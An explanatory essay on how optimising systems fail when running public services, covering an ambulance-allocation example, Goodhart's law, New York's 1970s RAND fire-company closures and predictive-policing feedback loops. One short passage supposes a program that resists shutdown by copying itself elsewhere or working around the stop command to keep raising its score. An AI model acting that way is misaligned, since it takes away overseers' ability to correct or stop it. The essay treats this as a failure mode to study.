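# How large optimising systems fail when they run public infrastructure and services

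## What an optimising system is and how it can go wrong

An optimising system chooses among possible actions to raise a score or meet a target. The term covers the organisation that acts on those choices as well as any software that makes them. Governments and utilities rely on such systems to place fire companies, direct police patrols, rank patients for transplants, issue debt notices to welfare recipients and balance power grids. Some are programs that search for the highest score. Others are closer to an office routine, in which a ministry sets a savings target and automates the steps towards it. These systems can break down, but they can also work as designed and still produce results that few people wanted, which can be hard to correct.

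### Ten ambulances and two districts

A made-up ambulance service has ten ambulances to share between a town and the countryside around it. Four in five calls come from the town. The average wait in the town, in minutes, is 24 divided by the number of ambulances there. In the countryside, where distances are longer, it is 36 divided by the number there.

This example has every part of an optimising system. The objective is the quantity the system is meant to raise or lower, such as the average wait over all calls. The available actions are the ways to split the ten ambulances, and constraints rule some of them out, since each district must have at least one. The two formulas are the model of the world, which predicts the result of each split. The data are the logs of past calls used to estimate the 24, the 36 and the four in five. The override is a person's power to set aside the system's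 decision in a particular case, as when a dispatcher hears that a rural caller is having a heart attack and sends a town ambulance anyway.

| Ambulances (town / countryside) | Wait in town | Wait in countryside | Average over all calls | Longer of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 3 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| 6 / 4 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 / 5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 / 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
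| 3 / 7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

If the objective is the lowest average wait, the best split is six ambulances for the town and four for the countryside, and town callers wait four minutes while rural callers wait nine. If the objective is the shortest worst wait, the best split is four for the town and six for the countryside, and everybody waits six minutes. The ambulances, the roads and the formulas are the same in both cases. The second split takes three minutes off each rural caller's wait and adds two minutes to each town caller's, and because town callers are four times as numerous, the average rises by a minute. The right split depends on what the service is for, which somebody has to decide because more data would not settle it. Anyone who picks the objective that is easiest to compute makes that decision without noticing.

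A constraint can restore part of what an objective leaves out. If the service still minimises the average wait but allows no district to wait more than eight minutes, the best split becomes five and five, which raises the average wait by about 17 seconds. This only works when somebody has noticed the omission, and under some assumptions the loss from an unnoticed omission can grow without limit.

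### Drift from intent and resistance to direction

Suppose the service settles on six and four, and after a year of nine-minute waits half of the rural callers have given up and drive to hospital themselves. Rural calls fall from one in five to one in nine in the logs. When the service feeds the new logs into the same software, the split with the lowest average wait is now seven and three. Rural waits rise to twelve minutes, while the average on the manager's screen improves from 5.0 to 4.4 minutes.

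This is drift from intent, a growing gap between what the system brings about and what those responsible for it, or those it serves, wanted. Here the cause is a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions shape the data it uses for its next decisions. Drift can also come from a changing population or a model that nobody has updated. The people responsible for a system and the people it serves may want different things. A farmer might have called the 6/4 split a failure on its first day, while the finance director thought it a success and perhaps still does. Anyone who claims that a system has drifted therefore has to specify whose intent it has drifted from.

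Resistance to direction is anything that keeps the system on its path after people with good reason try to correct or stop it. It can have quite different causes.

Resistance to shutdown can come from the software itself. A program that can take actions of its own might copy itself elsewhere or work around the stop command, because it can't raise its score once it is off. A planner that only prints a weekly rota can't do either. Readiness to accept correction or shutdown is called corrigibility, and it is hard to define formally.

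It can lie in physical or technical dependence. The ambulance service has closed its old control room and the dispatchers who knew the lanes have retired, so callers would be worse off if the planner were switched off. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, urges operators to ask whether they could still run by hand, or on legacy systems, if an AI application vanished overnight. When the Washington Metro had trouble with buggy power-monitoring software in 2007, the older, more reliable code had been kept and still ran. Going back to it took only 20 minutes per rail car, according to Places Journal's *Smart Cities*, an essay on faults in urban technology.

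An institution may also refuse to stop a system that it could switch off with a keystroke. The chief executive's bonus may depend on the average wait, and the minister may have already announced the scheme. The Y2K bug is a mild example of institutional delay. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. Organisations had decades to fix this, but thousands put it off until the repair cost more than $300 billion worldwide, according to Places Journal.

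One way to tell these apart is to imagine that someone with full authority orders the system to stop. If the problem is institutional, the order ends it. If the problem is dependence, the system stops but the service gets worse. The order fails only if the software itself resists it. Institutional problems need new incentives or laws, dependence needs a working fallback, and resistance needs a different design. A good remedy for one may do nothing for another, and real cases can easily involve more than one.

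### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The wait for an ambulance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, presumably survival. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern that has held so far "will tend to collapse" when people use it for control.

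*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that share this name. It describes a hypothetical regulator that cannot observe its true goal, G, but can observe a metric, M. The regulator accepts only states of the world in which M is above some threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also favours lucky errors. Suppose the measure M is the goal G plus random noise. The depot with the best times last month is then probably a good depot that also had a lucky month. If real differences and noise are normally distributed with equal spread, we should expect its true lead over the average depot to be half its measured lead. Manheim and Garrabrant think this problem is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that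 are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The two views are compatible, since the discount saves a manager from disappointment but does not remove the gap between the measured and the true lead.

In extremal Goodhart, pushing the measure to an extreme creates conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The ambulance formulas might fit well for four, five or six vehicles. For one rural ambulance the formula gives 36 minutes, but a lone ambulance is often out on another call, and then the wait could be hours. *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden, with a system behaving well at the settings people have tried and then badly at the first new one.

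In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Districts with short waits may have better survival partly because they are close to the hospital. Moving ambulances shortens the waits but doesn't bring patients closer to the hospital, so survival may improve less than expected. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who picks a windy site and builds so many windmills on it that the wind drops. They note that this can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship correctly.

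In adversarial Goodhart, people with their own aims manipulate the measure because they know it counts. For example, crews press the "arrived" button at the end of the street, before they reach the address. The standard story is from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Only this variant requires someone to game the system, so the other three can occur even in a service full of honest people.

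The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation, M equals G plus noise, and varies the shape of the noise. When the noise is normally distributed, the law is very weak. When extreme values are common enough (the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a strong version holds, in which a higher M goes with a lower G among the top-scoring options. Roughly, if a few depots have faulty clocks that log waits of zero, those depots take the top places in the league table. A manager can therefore learn rather little from a proxy's average accuracy, and the size of its errors when it is wrong matters more. The paper also suggests that the strong version may apply to essentially any algorithm that changes the complex environment it works in, with or without machine learning.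 That is a broad claim to draw from a one-line model, although it is not unusual for public records to contain a few very large errors.

### Bugs, outages and a blurred line

An ordinary bug makes software depart from what its designers specified, and an outage stops it from running. Places Journal gives the example of a 2012 bug in the juror system of Placer County, California, which summoned 1,200 people for the same day and jammed Interstate 80. Restoring the specified behaviour fixes this kind of fault. It would not help the rural callers in the ambulance example, because the planner always followed its specification.

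It can take weeks to tell the two apart. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for between four and five hours, as a precaution after what its *Nationwide Ground Stop* page describes as a technical problem. The Transportation Secretary blamed old switches and copper lines. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Others suspected AI because the FAA had recently begun to roll out an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but the tool's maker denied any connection (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026). Nearly three weeks later the FAA's administrator told Congress that the cause was a bad router installation in Arkansas. *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights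 Nationwide* (Travel Noire, 2026), which draws on Reuters and the Associated Press, reports that a defect in the main fibre line had complicated the work and that too much traffic then went through a backup copper line.

So this was an outage, and no objective caused it. But the older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and those attempts were presumably automatic. If so, each device was doing something sensible, but together they overwhelmed the network. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each part's automatic response makes conditions worse for the next. A cascade can happen without a bug in any single part, and it looks much like the failure of an optimising system that serves a narrow target well but its wider purpose badly.

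A system can resist correction even when it has no mistaken objective, as San Francisco's BART rail system did in 2006. A software bug shut it down three times in 72 hours. Staff immediately began building a backup to speed up recovery, but their work contributed to a hardware failure that caused the longest delay of all. Places Journal connects this with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with many tightly linked parts, and that added safeguards can raise the risk by adding complexity.

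### How far AI runs infrastructure in 2026

Nobody outside the utilities seems to know exactly how much AI they use. Connecticut's attorney general said in October 2026 that utilities in his state use AI but that how much is not public, and he asked the state regulator to find out (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). A month earlier, New York's Public Service Commission had ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The regulators were worried about dependence on AI (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). In Britain, the trade body techUK wants the government to map where operators have deployed AI and who is responsible for it (*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*).

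Much of the recorded use looks advisory, with software forecasting or recommending and a person deciding. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory's AI model of the power grid computed 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can. The model helps people understand the grid but does not operate its switches. Barcelona and Madrid test traffic measures on simulated copies of the city before building them.

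Systems that act by themselves also exist. In *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?*, Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar describe traffic lights that adapt to changing flows and energy systems that balance supply and demand in real time. They warn that such systems may favour districts with higher demand or better data. Some of these systems may owe little to recent AI. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, reports that plants and grids are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where software reads sensors and adjusts physical equipment directly. He also reports that some operators are exploring AI agents, which take a series of actions through software tools, for battery, solar and wind farms, though this doesn't mean they are already running them. Lee's company has an interest in the danger, and he doesn't say how many plants, grids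 or operators are involved.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the strongest general claim, that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. It predicts that AI will gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course, and it calls for safeguards now, before reversal becomes prohibitively costly. As a precedent, it cites utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. New York's list of inspections and customer service suggests that AI is not yet essential. But an advisory tool can end up making the decisions without any change to its software. A dispatcher who has twenty seconds and no other source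 of information will accept nearly every recommendation, so the option to override the tool provides little real control.

Most operators of critical infrastructure in Britain buy their AI rather than build it, according to techUK. Vlasova and colleagues observe that a purchased system can be hard to scrutinise or contest once it is in place. The people responsible for the service may then need the supplier's help to change the system's objective.

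## New York's fire company models, 1968 to 1976

Fire alarms in New York City nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the fire department barely grew. Some fire companies, each a single vehicle with its crew, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, almost one an hour. Engine companies pump water, and ladder companies force their way into buildings to rescue people. Mayor John Lindsay's administration turned to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had grown out of Air Force work, and they founded the New York City-RAND Institute. Its Fire Project ran from January 1968 to September 1975. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives an insider's history of the project, on which Kolesar worked.

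This optimising system consisted mostly of people. The researchers' models predicted how long companies would take to reach fires under different plans. Fire chiefs and mayors then chose a plan, including any firehouse closures, and they increasingly had a savings target to meet.

### The square-root law

The team spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records on punch cards. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes the team's simulation, which let them compare ways of locating, relocating and dispatching companies. Testing these on real streets would have been expensive or dangerous.

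The most useful results turned out to be much simpler. Kolesar had wondered aloud why there was no general law of fire protection, and Edward Blum, who led the project, answered at once that distance falls with the square root of the number of companies. If several companies share a region, each covers its own patch, and the typical trip grows with the width of the patch, which is roughly the square root of its area. Four times as many companies therefore halve the distance. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked this against theory, simulation and measurements. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, a RAND guide for other cities, gives the working formula:

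D = k √(A / (M − b))

D is the average distance in miles to the nearest free company, A is the area in square miles, M is the number of companies stationed in that area and b is the average number busy. For fire companies, k is about 0.55. The planner calculates b by multiplying the alarms per hour by the company-hours each alarm takes up.

A second formula gives travel time T for a distance D. On a short run, an engine speeds up for half the way and brakes for the other half. If it gains and loses speed at a rate a, each half takes √(D/a), so T(D) = 2√(D/a). On a longer run, it reaches its cruising speed v, and T(D) = v/a + D/v. D/v is the time the whole trip would take at cruising speed, and v/a is the time lost in starting and stopping. Walker's typical values for several cities are 2.10√D minutes up to 0.38 miles and 0.65 + 1.70D minutes beyond that. The 1.70 minutes per mile implies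 a cruising speed of about 35 miles an hour.

Suppose two districts each cover nine square miles and have nine fire companies. One has all nine companies free. The other has ten alarms an hour, and each takes up half a company-hour, so on average five companies are busy and four are free. The average distance to a fire is proportional to the square root of the area divided by the number of free companies. The square root of 9/9 is 1 and the square root of 9/4 is 1.5, so the average distance is 50% longer in the busy district, although the two look equally well protected on a map.

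| District | Companies | Busy | Free | Distance (miles) | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| Busy | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 2.05 |
| Quiet, one company closed | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| Busy, one company closed | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.27 |

Closing one company slows responses by about three seconds in the quiet district and about 13 in the busy one. A planner who ignored workload would therefore underestimate the harm of closures in the districts with the most alarms.

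The RAND team did not ignore it. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) takes four inputs: a region's area, its number of companies, its alarm rate and the service time per alarm. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, the journal version, gives the formula:

ET = α + β [A / (n − λES)]^γ

ET is the expected travel time, n is the number of companies, λ is the alarm rate and ES is the expected service time. The constants α, β and γ were estimated for New York. λES is the average number of busy companies, written as b above.

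The formula's inputs are more open to dispute. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, epidemiologists who became the models' fiercest critics, challenge them in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book. They say the team assumed an off-peak alarm rate of 40 percent of the peak rate instead of calculating it from the records, and assumed that two engines went to each alarm when the standard was three. They also object to the use of averages, and the arithmetic supports this objection. If seven of the nine companies are out on a bad night, the distance is more than double that of the quiet district. Walker himself recommends the formula only where more than two units are free on average.

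### Minutes in place of lives

The department wanted to save lives and property, but the researchers measured response time. Fatal fires are rare, which makes it hard to compare two plans by the number of deaths, and Carter and Ignall discuss using "internal" measures such as response time as proxies for outcomes. Travel time was also generally the only part of the response that relocating fire companies could change. In a 1975 justification quoted in Thomson's *Fire Department Performance Management* (2012), the researchers presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

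In 1972 or 1973 Edward Ignall, a member of the team, sent colleagues a memo in which he asked what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed to relate property damage to distance in the records for 1968 and 1969, then check the result against those for 1970 and 1971. He also listed the obstacles: the department had no recorded response times, nobody knew how large a fire had been when the engines arrived, and some fires burned unnoticed for much longer than others. The passages that Wallace and Wallace quote from the memo show that Ignall wanted to test the proxy and could see how difficult it would be. Wallace and Wallace take the memo as proof that the team knew its work was bad science and unethical, but the quoted passages don't show that the team knew it was unethical.

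RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) eventually gave a partial answer, based on 115,000 structural fires between 1968 and 1970. It counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents. An estimated 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the department dispatched the first company. The share that was serious on arrival rose with distance in nine out of ten cases examined. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5 percent per mile. The study's other comparisons suggest that this is a proportional increase, in which case an extra mile turns 50 serious fires in a thousand into 52 or 53. If it means percentage points, the effect is about 20 times larger.

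Shorter travel times were therefore better, but no one knew how many lives a minute saved. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993) say in *Improving Fire Department Productivity* that later attempts to estimate this had produced no valid general result, so planners had kept using travel time as a surrogate. Swersey was another member of the original team.

A second problem would have remained even if the researchers had known exactly what a minute of response time was worth. They looked for regions with better response times than other regions of the same hazard class, and proposed closures there. A third district, also of nine square miles, might have four companies that are nearly always in their stations. Its average distance would be the same as that of the busy district with nine companies, since each district has four free. If the busy district got a tenth company, its response times would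 become the shorter of the two. Under a rule that equalises response times, that company would then count as surplus, even though the busy district has ten alarms an hour and the other has hardly any.

The hazard classes could have corrected for this if they had reflected how often places burned. According to Wallace and Wallace, the classes were based mainly on building type, and rather loosely, with East Flatbush in Brooklyn in the same class as Riverdale in the Bronx. Thomson describes how the rule works over time. When the city has money, it adds companies where fires are frequent, and response times there fall. When money runs short, the same areas become the first candidates for cuts because their response times are low. She found this pattern again in the six closures of 2003 and the 20 that the department proposed in 2011. Twenty-one of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the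 most fires and medical calls.

Walker describes an alternative that the modellers later offered, the Parametric Allocation Model. It let the fire department choose a balance between equal travel times across regions and the lowest average travel time over all fires in the city. Moving the balance towards the lowest average gave more weight to places with many fires. The ambulance service faced the same choice.

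### Who decided on the closures

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies to alarms that seemed less serious, a policy known as adaptive response. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar, Swersey and colleagues, 1975) put the savings at more than $5 million a year and claimed that workloads were lighter and companies more fairly distributed.

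These first changes followed the models most closely, although accounts differ on how closely. Walker calls the square-root formula the principal model behind the decision. The two versions of the travel-time paper say that the city based the changes "partially" on their analysis, whereas Wallace and Wallace call it the sole basis. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, gives RAND the smallest role, writing that it "was not in the room when the decisions were made". She belongs to the family of John O'Hagan, the fire chief at the time, and wrote in his defence. Her claim is still compatible with the others, since a chief can rely on a formula without its inventors present.

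The later closures came from the fiscal crisis, which was severe by 1974. Green and Kolesar report that the mayor's office explicitly asked for more closures. The department now used the models to find the cuts that would least harm response times. From 1975 it also used a firehouse-siting model, which estimated the travel time to every alarm box in an area with and without a given company. The model could help an official choose between two stations, but the budget office had to judge whether the city could do without either one.

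Budget cuts also brought changes that no siting model had recommended. According to Wolfe, the department's workforce shrank by 19 percent during the crisis, while its number of companies fell by only 7 percent. In 1975 the department reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. A smaller crew may arrive just as fast but take longer to get water on the fire, and the travel-time formulas omit this delay because they cover only the trip to the alarm box. Wallace and Wallace put the time between reaching the box and getting water on the fire at two to ten minutes, longer than most of the journeys in the models.

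Politics and union opposition both affected the outcome. Green and Kolesar concede that some of the considerations were "overtly political", and Wallace and Wallace say that closed companies in white or integrated middle-class neighbourhoods often reopened. The researchers had noticed early on that the city kept the same number of companies on duty all day, although fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. They worked out several ways to match crews to the peak, but the firefighters' union defeated them all. The city did adopt a program that suggested temporary moves of companies into stretched areas, many times a day when alarms were most frequent. But it went ahead with the closures without ever adding the stronger evening cover that the researchers wanted.

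The union and the affected neighbourhoods sued and lost. Green and Kolesar say the decisions' strong analytic basis helped defeat the lawsuits. This is an institutional form of resistance to direction. Any mayor could have ordered a station reopened, as the reopenings show, but residents without influence at City Hall had to argue in court against a formula that measured minutes, when their complaint was about fires.

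Sources disagree even on the number of closures. Green and Kolesar give 24 closed locations by 1978, with ten companies permanently disbanded. According to Thomson, Wallace and Wallace count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe counts 28 disbanded between 1965 and 1977, and notes that the Bronx gained ten companies in those years and lost five. Her period starts before the expansion of 1967 and 1968, when the department opened new companies to cope with the fires, so a net gain since 1965 does not rule out a loss after 1972.

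### The charge that the closures fed the fires

Wallace and Wallace argue that the cuts triggered an epidemic of building fires and sped up the abandonment of housing. They describe fire as contagious. In their account, when companies arrive late or too few arrive, a fire that they might have confined to one room ruins the building. Nearby landlords then stop maintaining their buildings, and the neglected and empty ones burn too. More fires keep more companies busy, which slows later responses further.

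Wallace and Wallace also allege that the closures were meant to carry out "planned shrinkage", the idea of withdrawing services from poor neighbourhoods to hasten their decline, which Roger Starr proposed as the city's housing administrator in 1976. If they are right, the closures matched what City Hall intended but not what residents wanted. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence of harm. Starr had written about such ideas in the 1960s, but he made his proposal as an official after most of the closures. Wallace and Wallace also cite a 1970 memo to President Nixon in which his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan used RAND's fire data and recommended "benign neglect". In the passages they reproduce, Moynihan applies the phrase to the issue of race and proposes nothing about fire companies.

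The journalist Joe Flood made a related case in his book *The Fires*. It centres on O'Hagan, who, according to Flood, used faulty RAND work to please politicians and the real-estate industry and to punish opponents. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, a sympathetic review, describes the book as the story of a handful of officials who could have stopped the fires but did not. *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts*, by a graduate of RAND's own graduate school, lists Flood's technical complaints. One is that firefighters who timed their runs with stopwatches skewed the results, some to win more resources and others to avoid punishment, much as the adversarial form of Goodhart's law would predict. The reviewer suspects that RAND's work contributed to the fires but was surprised by how small a part the models play in the book.

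The stopwatch data look thin. The team timed about 2,000 runs by 15 units, and Wallace and Wallace say that 11 of the 15 were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine. But Walker reports very similar values for the travel-time curve in other cities, and when Swersey and colleagues compared a version of it with 50 fires in New Haven, the averages agreed closely. The formulas probably predicted travel times well enough, and the dispute is about what the city did with the predictions.

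Wallace and Wallace attacked a paper by Jan Chaiken, another of the RAND researchers, in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, which questioned the whole team's professional responsibility and competence. Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1980) replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They complained that the critics were repeating allegations they had been making for more than three years, and that Chaiken's paper barely mentioned New York. Kolesar did not change his view of the project later. In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, Kolesar (2012) looks for the reasons for its "high impact" so that other modellers can learn from them. Impact here means that officials used the models, which nobody disputes.

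### What the evidence can show about cause

The fires began before the closures. Alarms had doubled by 1968, and Wallace and Wallace date the contagious spread to that year, four years before the first company closed. Their case makes more sense as a claim about lost protection. The companies the city opened in 1968 may have been holding the fires back, and the cuts after 1972 removed some of that protection.

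The effect of the closures on fires is hard to test because the city closed companies mainly where fires were frequent. Neighbourhoods that lost a company would have had more fires than those that didn't, even if the closures had no effect. In the same few years, crews also shrank, the standard response fell from three engines to two, and the city installed voice alarm boxes that brought only one engine if the caller didn't speak.

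Citywide totals do little to settle whether closing fire companies increased fires and deaths. Wolfe notes that civilian fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, the year she gives for the peak in fires. By her figures, structural fires also fell from 56,810 in 1976 to 44,670 in 1978, while many of the companies were still closed. These declines count against the simplest version of the charge, but the Bronx lost nearly 303,000 residents during the 1970s, so fewer people and occupied buildings were at risk by 1978. A citywide figure can also hide a local loss. In New Haven, Swersey and colleagues calculated that closing one engine company would add less than five seconds to the city's average travel time but about 45 seconds in the area around its station.

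RAND's study of 115,000 fires comes closest to measuring the effect. In the busy district above, closing one company adds about an eighth of a mile to the average trip. If the figure of 5 percent per mile is read as a proportional increase, the extra distance would raise the number of fires already serious on arrival by less than 1 percent, far too little to explain the destruction of a neighbourhood. But the study covered years before the cuts and measured only the distance travelled by the first company to arrive. Many of the units that Flood writes about were second sections, which were backup crews for overworked companies. Closing one of these may leave the distance to the nearest firehouse unchanged and matter only when the first crew is already out. Wallace and Wallace say the damage happened at those times.

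The closures probably made some fires worse in districts that were already burning, but nobody has shown that they caused the epidemic. A better test would compare districts with similar fire histories that did and did not lose a company, and track the damage building by building. Ignall's memo had proposed part of this test, a comparison of damage with distance. RAND published its first findings on that question in 1977, more than four years after the city began closing companies.

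## Predictive policing and patrols that create their own data

Police records include crimes that officers come across on patrol, so a department that plans its patrols from its own records is partly planning from the results of earlier patrols. New York's fire models, by contrast, could treat alarm records as a count made by other people, because a fire company doesn't add to the number of alarms by waiting nearby.

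Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where officers should go or whom they should watch. PredPol, which forecasts where crime will happen, grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It became the most widely used product of its kind in the United States. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

### From crime reports to a patrol map

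*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that Los Angeles tested. Every hour, the police records server sent out the date, time, type and address of each new crime of the chosen types. At 4 a.m. a program used the past 365 days of these records to score every 150-metre square on the map. The 20 highest-scoring squares became the day's patrol boxes for each shift. Commanders printed the map for roll call and told officers to spend their free time on shift in the boxes.

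The program scores a square with a formula borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the square at time t, and μ is its long-term background rate. Each past crime, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary extra risk that fades at the rate ω. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.

The formula takes no account of how a crime got into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find because they are there. Burglary victims usually phone the police whether or not a patrol car is in the street. Drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so records of it mainly show where officers have looked. For both kinds of incident, the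 software forecasts where police will record crime and selects 20 boxes to cover as much of that recorded crime as possible.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model the problem with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crime records from district A and black balls for records from district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. In the simplest version, residents report nothing and the officer finds crime at its true rate.

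Suppose a visit to either district has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The officer happens to visit A and finds a crime. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so the chance that the next visit goes to A is two in three. Another discovery in A raises it to three in four. The officer may still go to B, but the odds have no tendency to return to even.

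The long-run share of patrols in A follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the officer could end up spending 95% of all days in one of two identical districts. With six red and four black, A's share averages 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, it stays within about 1.5 points of 60% in most runs. A long record therefore makes the result more predictable but not more accurate. If the 600 came from heavier policing in the past, the urn preserves that pattern.

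The loop also hides the mistake. The department expects 60% of new records to come from A, sends 60% of its patrols there and gets 60% of its records from there. A manager who checks the forecasts against the new records finds nothing wrong, so the mistake is hard to correct even in a department that wants to.

Now suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If B holds a share x of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is 11x / (10(1 − x) + 11x). This is 52.4% when x is 50%, and 90.8% when x is 90%. The chance is always a little higher than B's share, so that share slowly rises, and in the limit B gets every patrol.

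Ensign and colleagues count this as a failure because their goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. An officer who only wanted to find the most crimes should go to B every day. The criticism is fair if police owe both districts some protection, or if extra patrols in one place bring diminishing returns, but the urn model can't establish either condition.

The drift is also very slow when the rates are this close. The ratio of black to red balls grows with the tenth root of the number of red balls, so moving from an even split to nine patrols in ten would take a 3.5-billion-fold increase in A's records. Over any period that matters to a city, the starting records and early luck would decide the split. Larger differences in rates and shorter memories speed up the drift. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and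 deleted each ball with a 1% chance per day to mimic PredPol's limited memory. The district with the most records should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen district. In both cases, its share was moving towards 100% within 1,000 simulated days. A department that always patrols the top-ranked box, instead of drawing lots, could reach 100% immediately.

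### What resident reports change

Residents' calls reach the police from both districts, wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight and both follow the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, B's long-run share of patrols x satisfies

x = λ_B(1 + x) / [λ_B(1 + x) + λ_A(2 − x)]

In the factor 1 + x, the 1 represents residents' reports, which arrive every day, and the x represents discoveries, which happen only when there is a patrol. The solution is close to the true share of crime.

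| Pair of districts | Busier district's share of crime | Its patrols, discoveries only | Its patrols, half resident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland, most records and second most | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, most records and random district | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports weaken the loop without removing it, but an error of one to five percentage points is a much smaller problem than sending every patrol to one place.

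The correction removes the remaining error by discarding some discoveries. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball has the other colour. Suppose that A gets 900 of 1,000 visits and both districts have a rate of 10%. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B, which leaves nine in each. If B's rate is 11%, about 9.9 of its 11 discoveries are kept, and the ratio is again correct. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

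A police department could filter its records in this way without access to the vendor's code. In 300 year-long simulations of PredPol itself, the uncorrected patrol shares swung widely and did not settle at the true rates, even with many resident reports in the data. With the filter, they fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio. The filter discards nine in ten discoveries from a heavily patrolled district, and it can't help a district that gets no patrols, because there are no discoveries to reweight.

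The solution also doesn't correct for differences in how often residents report crime. If two districts have equal crime but residents of one report it half as often, the equal-weight urn sends that district a third of the patrols instead of half. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might stop working when reporting is skewed.

### Oakland's drug records

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) showed how far police records can differ from an independent estimate of drug use. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population of Oakland, a set of simulated residents matching the city's demographics, and estimated how many used drugs from a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, than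 elsewhere.

They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. It would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested similar drug use in both groups. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in its data, without any feedback loop.

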